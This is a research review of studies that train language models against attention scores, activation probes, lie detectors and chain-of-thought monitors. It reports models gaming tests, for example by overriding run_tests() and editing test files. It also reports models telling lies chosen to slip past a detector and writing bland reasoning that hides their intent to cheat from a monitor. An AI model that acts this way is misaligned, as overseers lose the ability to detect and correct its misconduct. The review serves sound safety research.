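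Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no model had produced those patterns. The search had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each review, whereas a real model learns its attention together with the rest of the network. They also pointed out that one explanation can be good even if another exists. They trained whole models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. This worked, but the patterns were less extreme than those from the search.

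They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide to which words matter. On IMDb film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered attention. So the original weights carried information about which words mattered, and training had removed much of it from the altered weights while the predictions stayed nearly the same. This supports treating an ordinary model's attention as informative, but it's a bad sign for anyone who wants to train on attention.

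Pruthi and colleagues tested the case closest to an attention reward. They chose forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_i\Big)$$

If half of the attention is on forbidden words, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and it approaches zero as that share does. They selected tasks in which a model needs the forbidden words to do well. In one, it had to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, with data in which gender was a strong clue. In another, it had to identify gender from pronouns. In a third, it had to judge a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached, and every word of the review was forbidden. The results for BERT, with a penalty on the head that attended most to forbidden words, were:

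| Task | Attention on forbidden words | Accuracy | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Gender | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Film review | 96.2% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |

The penalized models could not have been this accurate without the forbidden words, so they were still using them, which is concealment as defined at the start.

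The researchers found two ways in which simpler models got around the penalty. Recurrent networks passed information about a pronoun to the positions next to it before the attention step. When the researchers set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, such a network still got over 99 percent of the gender questions right. Networks that couldn't share information this way made the vectors of the forbidden words longer. A weight of 0.5 on a value of 2 contributes 1 to the output, and so does a weight of 0.01 on a value of 100. Unlike the shift along (1, −2, 1), this compensation doesn't depend on a coincidence among the values of the other words. In the film review task, some of the simpler networks lost accuracy, perhaps because they were too small to get around the penalty.

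People who saw the penalized attention drew the wrong conclusion. Three graduate students looked at biographies with the attended words highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalized attention, although the penalized model was as accurate as before and still relied on gender. Pruthi and colleagues warn that a company could use this to mislead a regulator deliberately. A company that added the same penalty to make its model fairer could also end up with the hidden bias and believe that it had succeeded.

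Later work has mostly moved away from treating attention as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to find the important words when other methods exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it didn't work as an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considered the dispute unlikely to end soon. Rewarding attention raises the narrower question of whether attention still shows what a model uses once the attention itself has been trained. On that question, the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter doesn't contradict Pruthi's result.

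### Whether the new methods invite gaming

Of the three recent designs, Reinforced Attention Learning is the most exposed to this problem, because its gradient passes through the attention weights, as Pruthi's penalty does. After a wrong answer, its extra term only requires the attention to change. A shift along a direction like (1, −2, 1) meets that requirement without improving anything. The same can happen when two heads change in ways the average over heads doesn't reflect, or when the last layer moves its attention to positions where earlier layers have already copied the same information. However, there is no fixed pattern to fake, and the loss on the words still favors right answers. Li and colleagues don't test for any of this. Their benchmarks grade answers, so a model could attend to the wrong part of a picture and still score well.

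The Attention Process Reward Model uses its score as a plain number in a policy gradient, so training doesn't push attention along paths that leave the outputs unchanged. Training can still favor answers that the scorer overrates. Han and colleagues report no test for gaming either, though two of their results come close to one. The score keeps rising during training, as they intend, but it would also rise if the model were gaming it. With $\beta$, the weight on the score, at 0.5 rather than 0.3, the smaller model solved two fewer problems on each of two competition benchmarks, AIME and AMC. They suggest that too large a weight weakens the reward for right answers, which may be so, but a difference of four problems is too small to show it. It would be more informative to check whether high scores still go with right answers late in training, using a scorer that had no part in the reward.

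All three methods also train for correct answers, and none tries to change what a model values. If a model fools the scorer on a math problem, the undeserved score is the only gain its designers would object to, and the model is still penalized for a wrong answer. Deception is different because the lie itself may earn the reward. If the labels for the ranking loss came from satisfied users instead of an answer key, the scorer would learn to give high scores to the internal states behind any answer that users like, including a flattering lie.

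Liu's method ties attention more closely to what a model uses. It treats the attention weights as probabilities for deleting words, deletes a few, and measures how far the model's representation of the text moves. A policy gradient then raises the weights on words whose deletion moves it most, while another term lowers the reward when a deletion increases the model's errors. Deleting a word from the input also removes copies of its information at neighboring positions, so a model could no longer hide a pronoun's information there. On a set of film reviews, the method raised the accuracy of the language model Llama3-8B by about 16 points, to 84 percent. But it rewards attention to any influential word, including words that should not be influential. In a classifier that relies on gender, it would tend to raise the weight on "he" and "she", which would make the bias easier to see and might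 also make it stronger.

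## Probe scores as rewards and penalties

A probe needs far less training data than attention scorers do, because it only has to detect one concept in a network's activations. Several research groups have used a probe's output as a reward or penalty, but in some cases the activations came from a model other than the one being trained.

### The reward model's activations

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favor sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe to the reward model's own activations as it read an answer. They used about 400 labeled examples. In questions with a known answer, they counted agreement as sycophantic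 only if the user and the assistant were both wrong, so that the probe would not penalize agreeing that the earth is round. They then subtracted the probe's score $S$ from the original reward $R$:

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

Suppose the reward model gives a flattering answer 3.0 and a frank one 2.5, and the probe scores them 2 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.25$, subtracting $\lambda$ times the probe score gives totals of 2.5 and 2.75, so the frank answer gets the higher reward.

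Papadatos and Freedman used this reward to choose among comments, not to train a chatbot. They had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest total. They measured sycophancy as the gap between how often a comment became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem and how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. For one existing chatbot, these rates were 70 and 7 percent, a gap of 63 points. Choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the corrected one. With a second reward model, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the correction narrowed it faster.

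Choosing the best of 32 is mild optimization, since it can make any particular answer at most 32 times more common. If comments that fool the probe appear once in 10,000 samples, one would be selected less than once in 300 times. The experiment shows that the probe ranks ordinary comments usefully, but it hardly tests what would happen if a model searched for the probe's mistakes. The reward is also behaviorist, like one from a frozen copy, because the reward model takes only text as input.

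### A frozen copy's activations

Goodfire's training run is the largest success so far. It used probes on a frozen copy of the model to score the model's corrections. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the run. The team started with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and asked it about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, then checked nearly 5 million claims in the answers and labeled 23 percent of them unsupported, or about 15 per answer.

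Four probes learned from these labels and from Gemini's grades of attempted corrections. During training they worked as follows:

1. A localization probe finds each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. The model in training looks at the flagged claim again. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
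4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that the continuation dealt with the error, and this becomes the reward.

The frozen copy also judges the continuation as text. An illegible one earns −0.2, and one that is too vague earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are roughly

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\text{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}} - \mu)$$

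where clip keeps a number between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier than corrections. Before training, 69 percent of the model's retractions were sound, but only 15 percent of its corrections fixed the error, so the model could have done well by retracting everything. The factor of 0.65 discourages this, as does $\mu$, which rises whenever retractions exceed 40 percent of the total. With $\mu = 0$, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns 0.585, and a correction beats it only if the probe gives the correction a higher probability than that.

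After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more cautious and less likely to build on its earlier errors. The remaining 13 came from the errors that the corrections and retractions themselves resolved. At that rate, an answer that would have had 15 false claims has about 6.

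Much of this didn't require training the model. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, the original model gets a reduction of 24.9 points just from having its corrections inserted. The 58 percent also depends on writing 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to pick the best. With the same probes and insertions, but without training or choosing among candidates, the original model reaches about 31 percent.

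The 10 points are the most interesting result for understanding what the model learned. The reward scored only corrections and retractions, never the original answers, yet the trained model's original answers were more accurate even with the probes off. It made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it had not just become evasive. This is some evidence that what it learned generalized beyond the corrections and retractions that the probes scored. One weakness is that Gemini graded the results with much the same instructions it had used to label the training data, so a consistent error in its grading could count as an improvement. The researchers checked samples of its grades by hand.

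The main practical advantage is lower cost. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire gives a lower figure for the probes, roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps. The probes also recovered information missing from the model's own ratings. Choosing the best of 256 corrections by the original model's 1-to-10 ratings worked nearly 15 percentage points less often than choosing by the probes.

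The researchers then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections, and the success rates were essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was "far easier than changing representations".

This result is encouraging for continued use of the probes, but it isn't a strong test of concealment. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained gained nothing by changing its own activations. The result shows only that those activations didn't drift much for other reasons. The comparison also used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization.

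### Toxicity and the learner's own activations

Wehner and Fritz tried both arrangements on a small scale. Of their methods, only the supervised one ran the probe on the model being trained. They also ran their preference method with an ordinary toxicity classifier, which reads the text, instead of the probe.

To see whether toxicity was still detectable after training, the researchers tested probes that had not been used in training and fitted new ones to the trained model. They report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response above a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The original model wrote toxic responses to 22 or 23 percent of the test prompts.

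| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of unused probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The supervised method trained the model on toxic comments, so the penalty could at most limit the damage. It had little effect, as the difference between 38 and 35 percent is three responses out of 100, in one run of each condition. The probe used in training lost some accuracy, with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the scores of toxic and harmless text fell together but stayed in much the same order, which would explain why new probes worked so well.

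The preference method reduced toxicity, but the text classifier reduced it more. Surprisingly, the probes lost more accuracy when the researchers had not used a probe to choose the responses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer responses chosen with a probe gives it an incentive to keep the features that the probe detects. But the model never receives the probe's scores, only pairs of texts with one marked as better. The texts in pairs chosen with a probe may differ more along the direction that the probe measures, so learning to tell them apart may preserve that direction. The difference in accuracy loss could also be chance, since each condition was run only once.

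A probe that still works after training is useful to auditors, but it doesn't show that the training changed what the model is inclined to write. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the preference method removed toxic reasoning or only toxic outputs.

### Penalties for reward hacking

In the toxicity experiments, the model had little to gain by evading the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, used a task that rewarded the behavior they wanted to prevent. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. They told the model that a function called run_tests() would check each solution, but deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace it by writing a function with the same name, which could approve any solution. Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09 percent of its answers. It discovered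 the trick after 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by the end of training it cheated on 79 percent of the test problems.

The researchers then fitted a probe to examples of this trick and made each flagged answer lose as much reward as a correct solution earns. None of the three penalized runs learned to cheat, although the probe was right about only 80 percent of answers during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, with random mistakes, did worse. One of its three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent. *Steering RL Training* suggests the probe might be detecting precursors of cheating.

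The penalized models also left the tests alone afterwards, when the loophole was open and cheating was no longer monitored. This resembles the test with the probe switched off, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to reject cheating. Each penalized run contained at most three successful tricks among some 50,000 answers, so the penalty may have kept the models from discovering that cheating earned reward.

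The same researchers soon found that three runs are also too few to rely on. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each condition ten times and added two more tasks. This time they trained their standard probe on general examples of deception, as a designer would if nobody knew how the model might cheat, and ran it on the activations of the model being trained. In most of the penalized runs, the model still learned to cheat.

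Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. A solution that passes earns 3, whether it is genuine or not, and a flagged answer loses 3. Let $t$ be the share of tricks that the probe flags, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. A trick then earns $3 - 3t$ on average and an honest attempt earns $3s - 3f$, so cheating pays better when

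$$1 - t > s - f$$

The model starts out solving about 20 percent of the problems. The simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy misses 10 percent of tricks and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, so both sides equal 0.1 and the two strategies earn the same at first. In testing, the general deception probe flagged only 51 percent of tricks and about 10 percent of honest answers. The left side is then 0.49 and the right side 0.10, so cheating would have earned more reward even if the model had done nothing to evade the probe.

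In testing, a probe fitted to this trick flagged 92 percent of its uses and about 6 percent of honest answers. The left side of the inequality is then 0.08 and the right side 0.14, and the penalty did suppress cheating. By the same inequality, making the problems easier should also help, since a model that can solve half of them gains less by cheating. Without a monitor, models learned to cheat in 60 percent of runs on an easier set of problems, compared with all runs on the standard set.

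### Did the models evade the probe?

Wong and colleagues separated two ways in which a probe can fail as training goes on. The model can write text that the original probe would have missed anyway, or its activations on the same text can change. To measure the change, they ran the same response $y$ through the trained model and the original and compared the probe's scores:

$$\text{drift} = g(h_\theta(y)) - g(h_{\theta_0}(y))$$

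When the researchers penalized tricks with the general deception probe, the model first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. The model's activations changed only after cheating had become common, and by the end the average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe fitted to the trick had been trained on three earlier runs. When the researchers repeated those runs with the penalty, there was no drift. In seven new runs, which presented the problems in a different order, the drift was −0.32. The penalty still suppressed cheating in the new runs, so a designer who looked only at the model's behavior would not have noticed that the probe was losing accuracy.

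Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to disguise its activations. The formula for the policy gradient shows that it does not directly favor such a disguise, so the drift needs another explanation. A commenter who had done similar experiments suggested that a model that keeps producing tricks stops regarding them as deceptive. Some drift (−0.17) occurred even without a probe in the reward. Training a fresh model to imitate text from the penalized runs, without a probe, produced about as much drift as the penalty had. The commenter also asked the models 20 questions about whether overriding the tests was acceptable. The original model accepted it in 6, a model trained without a probe in 10, and one trained against the probe in 14.

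This explanation fits the evidence well, although a 20-question quiz is a rough measure. Whether or not it is correct, the model keeps cheating and the probe detects less of it, which is concealment in the sense used here. But if the commenter is right, the model's values changed for the worse, and a better deception probe wouldn't help much because the model would no longer represent its tricks as deceptive.

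When the penalty made up more of the reward, runs learned to cheat less often, but their activations drifted more. Forty percent of the runs ended up giving only wrong answers when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight. Discarding flagged answers, so that they had no effect on the reward-based update, prevented drift entirely, but it did not stop the tricks that the probe missed.

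Results on the two other tasks depended heavily on the probe. In one, the model answered patients' questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the half credit, when the questions were easier, the probe's threshold was lower and flagged answers were discarded. This approach was wasteful, because at that threshold the probe had flagged 48 percent of the acceptable answers in testing.

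In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and got double credit for the number of facts, so it invented facts. The best probe reduced the rate of answers with invented facts by only 9 points. It had caught 68 percent of them in testing but only about 30 percent during training. A large language model that read and scored the biographies reduced the rate by 86 points.

Goodfire also used probes to reduce hallucinations, but succeeded. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on millions of claims and hundreds of thousands of corrections that the model had written. Their reward also gave no extra credit for a false claim unless a probe or the text judge made a mistake, whereas in the biography task, every invented fact that the probe missed raised the reward. Goodfire's result is therefore good evidence that a probe can be used to teach a model something its designers can't practically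 check by other means, but much weaker evidence that a probe can overcome a reward that favors dishonesty.

### Conduct that is visible in the output

All of the conduct in these experiments was detectable from the text. A simple program can find a function called run_tests() in an answer, a classifier can recognize an insult, and a web search can check a date. The researchers needed such checks to measure whether the training had worked. As a result, the experiments do not show whether a probe can correct conduct that looks innocent from outside, and correcting such conduct is the main reason to reward internal states.

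A probe may add little when the output already shows the cheating, as a small experiment in 2026 illustrates. The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and a flawed checker for arithmetic problems, which also accepted the answer that results from treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this flaw by itself. When the experimenter printed the wrong answer in the prompt, gave an example of copying it and made the problems harder, the model learned within about five steps to copy it every time. A probe then separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt separated them perfectly. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than guessing (AUC 0.565).

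The experimenter then tried to produce a less visible trick by requiring several lines of working before the copied number. The model learned to do the arithmetic instead of faking the working, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. It never wrote a plausible calculation that ended in the copied number, so the reward had no such behavior to strengthen. A more capable model might write one, so a single run of each version on one small model can't show how often hidden tricks would arise.

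Goodfire's probes judged corrections better than the model's own ratings did. The errors weren't easy to check, but a grader with a search engine could still find them. A harder test would use statements that the experimenter can recognize as false but the grader can't, as experiments with lie detectors do.

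## Penalizing detected lies and written reasoning

Lie detectors could help companies that train chatbots on people's ratings, because raters who don't know the facts may prefer a pleasant falsehood to an unwelcome truth, and having experts check every answer is expensive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a cheaper method in which a detector flags suspicious answers and experts check only those. Lies that the detector misses still earn the highest ratings, so the model could become honest or learn to evade the detector.

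### The lie detector experiment

Cundy and Gleave used language models to write about 65,000 scenarios. In each, an AI assistant has several pieces of information, at least one of them awkward, and a user asks about it. Every scenario comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, which must contradict the assistant's information. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that usage is up 12 percent.

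The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers fitted a linear probe to activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of each answer. This used 5 percent of the scenarios.
2. They ran the probe on the remaining answers and simulated a rater's choice between the two answers in each pair. An undetected lie was worth 2 to the rater, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.
3. They trained a copy of Llama on those choices.

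The simulated rater sometimes chooses the less valuable answer. The probability of preferring the lie is

$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which gives an undetected lie a 73 percent chance of beating the truth. Cundy and Gleave put the chance for a detected lie at about 5 percent, but a reward of −1 against 1 gives 12 percent. To get 5 percent, the detected lie would have to be worth −2. The discrepancy makes little difference to what follows.

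The researchers varied the detector's sensitivity by moving its threshold, and it caught between 35 and 99.8 percent of lies across the settings they tried. Catching more than 99 percent also meant flagging over 10 percent of truthful answers. Every flag takes an expert's time, so a company would be tempted to choose a less sensitive setting.

The detector had no role after the second step. Because it always ran on the original model's activations, the model in training could get past it only by writing different text, as with Goodfire's frozen copy.

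### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, and a model lies without any idea of which ones it will catch. A lie then earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

An honest answer earns 1, so lying at random pays only if the detector catches less than a third of lies.

The same calculation shows why a company might want a detector. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 known lies catches 80 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest answers. Finding those 300 lies and checking every flagged answer takes about 18,000 expert judgments. If the experts instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch 15 percent of lies. A lie would then earn 1.55, which is more than the truth earns, compared with −0.4 when the detector is used.

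Cundy and Gleave first trained Llama with GRPO. They trained a reward model on the rater's choices, then had Llama write eight answers to each question and learn from the reward model's scores. When the detector caught most lies, the trained model was mostly honest. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of the model's answers were lies. With less sensitive detectors, that share jumped to over 85 percent. The paper gives different thresholds for this switch in different places, ranging from about 60 to 75 percent of lies caught.

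That is far above one third. The reward model's inaccuracy can't explain the gap. If it couldn't tell the two kinds of lie apart, it would learn only how often the rater preferred lies overall, and that share drops below half once the detector catches about 38 percent of lies (34 percent if detected lies win only 5 percent of the time).

One of the deceptive models was trained with a detector that caught 57 percent of the lies in the dataset. Telling lies chosen at random would have brought an average reward of 0.29, less than a third of the reward for honesty, yet 93 percent of the model's answers were lies. Constant lying beats honesty only if more than two thirds of the lies go undetected, so the model must have learned to tell lies that the detector was likely to miss. A direct check supports this, since nearly all the lies from the deceptive models got past the detector that had labeled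 their training data. A real model thus reached the same end point as the earlier example with three responses.

Many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers, though below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A company that kept its original threshold would have seen very few alarms and might have concluded that the model was honest.

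Cundy and Gleave trained a second, better reward model on the exact rewards instead of the rater's choices. The model being trained then needed a more sensitive detector to stay honest. The second reward model was better at recognizing lies the detector had missed, so it gave the model being trained more information about the detector's mistakes. When the detector caught 88 percent of lies, the reward model recognized about 35 percent of the lies the detector missed, and the trained model lied in roughly a quarter of its answers. When the detector caught 70 percent, the reward model recognized 55 percent of the missed lies, and the trained model lied in about 90 percent of its answers.

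The models that stayed honest probably did so because they never found the lies that would have earned more reward. At the detector's most sensitive settings, an undetected lie was still worth twice as much as the truth, but the data contained so few of these lies that the reward model hardly learned what they looked like. More capable reward models learn from fewer examples, so the same detector might not be enough for them. But detectors also improve with scale. The detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

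In a preliminary variant, no expert checked the detector's results, which would save tens of thousands of judgments. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80 to 90 percent of lies, but lying increased again above 90 percent. The most sensitive detectors also penalize many honest answers, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that the reward model learns from these mistakes what triggers the detector.

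### Training on fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no reward model. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. At realistic detection rates, the share of lies stayed below 25 percent.

With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, 15 percent of the DPO model's answers were lies. By the paper's figures, a model that lied as often as the rater preferred lies would have lied 17 percent of the time, or 23 percent if detected lies win 12 percent of the time. So the DPO model may have learned roughly how often the rater preferred lies, without learning which lies the detector missed. It saw only one lie per question and was never trained on scores for its own lies.

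Calling the DPO models honest is a little generous, because they still lied on 15 percent of the test questions. That is a modest improvement on the original Llama, which lied on 22 percent, partly because some scenarios state that an outsider is forcing the assistant to lie. DPO's main benefit was avoiding the collapse into lying that GRPO produced.

In both methods, the detector labeled the answers once, before training began. Wehner and Fritz also fixed their scores in advance when they reduced toxicity, and this seemed to offer some protection. The GRPO results show that it isn't enough, because a reward model trained on fixed labels extends them to unlabeled answers, and the model being trained can then search those answers for the detector's mistakes.

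A KL penalty limits the search by holding the model close to its starting point, which helps here because that starting point is fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero. With a weaker penalty, about 90 percent of the answers became undetected lies, and at the weakest setting the answers were also formulaic. With a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it hardly mattered. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalty is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

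These results come from one artificial dataset, with simulated raters and a detector trained on the same kind of scenario it later judged. In practice, a detector would face lies unlike those it was trained on and would catch fewer of them. The exact switching point therefore probably won't carry over to other settings. It is more likely to remain well above the break-even point for random lying, because that depends only on the model's ability to learn which lies work.

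### Penalizing stated intent to cheat

Written reasoning can be monitored without the activations and labeled examples that a lie detector needs, because anyone can read it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), describes how one of OpenAI's most advanced models found two ways during training to pass programming tests without really running them. The model often wrote plainly that it was going to get around the tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, caught 95 percent of these cases when it could read the reasoning, but only 60 percent when it saw just the actions and the final output.

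The team then asked whether penalizing such statements would stop the cheating. They gave a less advanced model small codebases with failing tests. The model could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the researchers undid the edits. They could therefore detect cheating without relying on the model's reasoning.

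Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat more and more, and stated its intent to cheat in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious. This model cheated less and wrote genuine solutions more often, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. The model described sensible fixes in its reasoning and then changed the tests.

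Early in training, the penalized model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalized model and cheated no more often. Only later did it start to hide its cheating. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before that happened, but could also put the measure in the reward and wouldn't need to read the reasoning. To a developer without such a measure, the later model would just look better behaved than the earlier one.

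Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter. The model trained without a penalty wrote up to 32 solutions, and the researchers took the first one the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized model's accepted solutions but stayed low among the filtered model's. However, by the middle of training, the filtered model often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries.

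There is reason to expect a penalty on written reasoning to cause concealment faster than a probe in the reward. Of the two, only the penalty on reasoning gives the policy gradient two versions of the same lie with different rewards. Suppose the model makes the same edit to a test twice, once after writing that it will cheat and once after writing something bland. The monitor flags the first attempt, which earns 0, and passes the second, which earns 1. Training then makes the bland reasoning more likely without making the edit less likely.

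These cheats were simple enough for the model to carry out without writing down its reasoning. A cheat that takes many steps to plan might be much harder to hide, because the model would need written reasoning to plan it. Baker and colleagues raise this point, but expect models to do more and more without written reasoning as they improve. The monitor also couldn't see the model's actions, and one that saw the edits would have caught some of these cases.

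OpenAI recommended leaving the reasoning unrewarded so that it stays useful for monitoring. When OpenAI released two models for anyone to download in August 2025, it stated in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that it had put no direct pressure on their reasoning.

### Spillover from outputs to reasoning

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to protect it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a finding from Jacob Drori and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes the answer can also change the reasoning.

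Early experiments on this spillover used logic puzzles and a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector and then explain its answer. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the explanation only. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning too, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

Another puzzle had no honest solution, because the researchers had altered the stored answer. The model could pass only by tampering with the program that checked its answers or by reading the stored answer from it. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the model's visible text, the phrase almost vanished from its reasoning as well. The model still read the stored answer and succeeded just as often. In a third version, a language model judged whether the visible text mentioned reading the checking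 program. Such mentions then became rarer in both the visible text and the reasoning. The model's success rate was at first about 11 percentage points lower, but a run four times as long reached 87 percent, above the average for the shorter runs.

There are two explanations, and both could be true. The first is the shared parameters. If the model learns not to write a word in one place, it may become less likely to write it anywhere. The second follows from the policy gradient. Let $c$ be the reasoning and $o$ the answer to a question $q$. The reward depends only on $o$, but it multiplies

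$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, o \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid c, q)$$

so it also reinforces the reasoning that came before a well-rewarded answer. Suppose that reasoning which mentions the cheat leads to an answer that mentions it 60 percent of the time, and that other reasoning does so 10 percent of the time. If a mention costs the whole reward of 1, the two kinds of reasoning earn 0.4 and 0.9 on average. Training will favor the second kind even though nobody reads either.

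The researchers tried to block the first path by training separate models to reason and to answer. This sometimes kept the penalized word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. Separating the models can't block the second path, because the reasoning model still learns from the answers' scores. A commenter suggested giving the reasoning and the answer different vocabularies.

These cases were deliberately easy, and a model can easily avoid one word. Spillover that removed reasoning the model needs would be more worrying. The longer run suggests that a model can sometimes lose such reasoning and still do the task, but it was a single run.

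### Rewards that contradict the instructions

The experiments so far all penalized saying something. Yan and Hewitt removed that element as well. Their reward depended only on the answer and didn't penalize any statement, but it favored something other than what the instructions asked for. They used three tasks:

- The instructions set a maximum length, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
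- The model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude, and the reward favored Gemini.
- The model had to write a correct program, and the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

They trained three models on each task, along with control models whose reward matched the instructions. On average, the control models did the wrong thing 5 percent of the time, and the others did it 87 percent of the time. A monitor then read the question and the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. It flagged only 18 percent of the cases in which the model did the wrong thing.

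In the length task, the agent reasoned mostly about how to stay within the limit, but could then give an answer three times as long as allowed. In the programming task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to a few uninformative words by the end. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one helped only a little, and not at all in the task with Gemini and Claude, because the agent hardly ever mentioned in its reasoning which company's model had written a response.

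Yan and Hewitt deleted the length limit from the instructions and trained again, to test whether the contradiction was making the models hard to monitor by giving them something to explain away. Two of the three models became even harder to monitor. The third became somewhat easier to monitor because its reasoning listed the many topics it was going to cover, which revealed how long the answer would be.

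It is doubtful whether this counts as concealment, because nothing shows that the models ever had a thought about favoring Gemini and left it out. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the model first wrote about cheating and later stopped. Reinforcement learning can train a model to favor Gemini without the model reasoning about it. The result is the same for someone who relies on the monitor, but the remedy may differ, because removing all pressure from the reasoning can't restore a thought the model never had.

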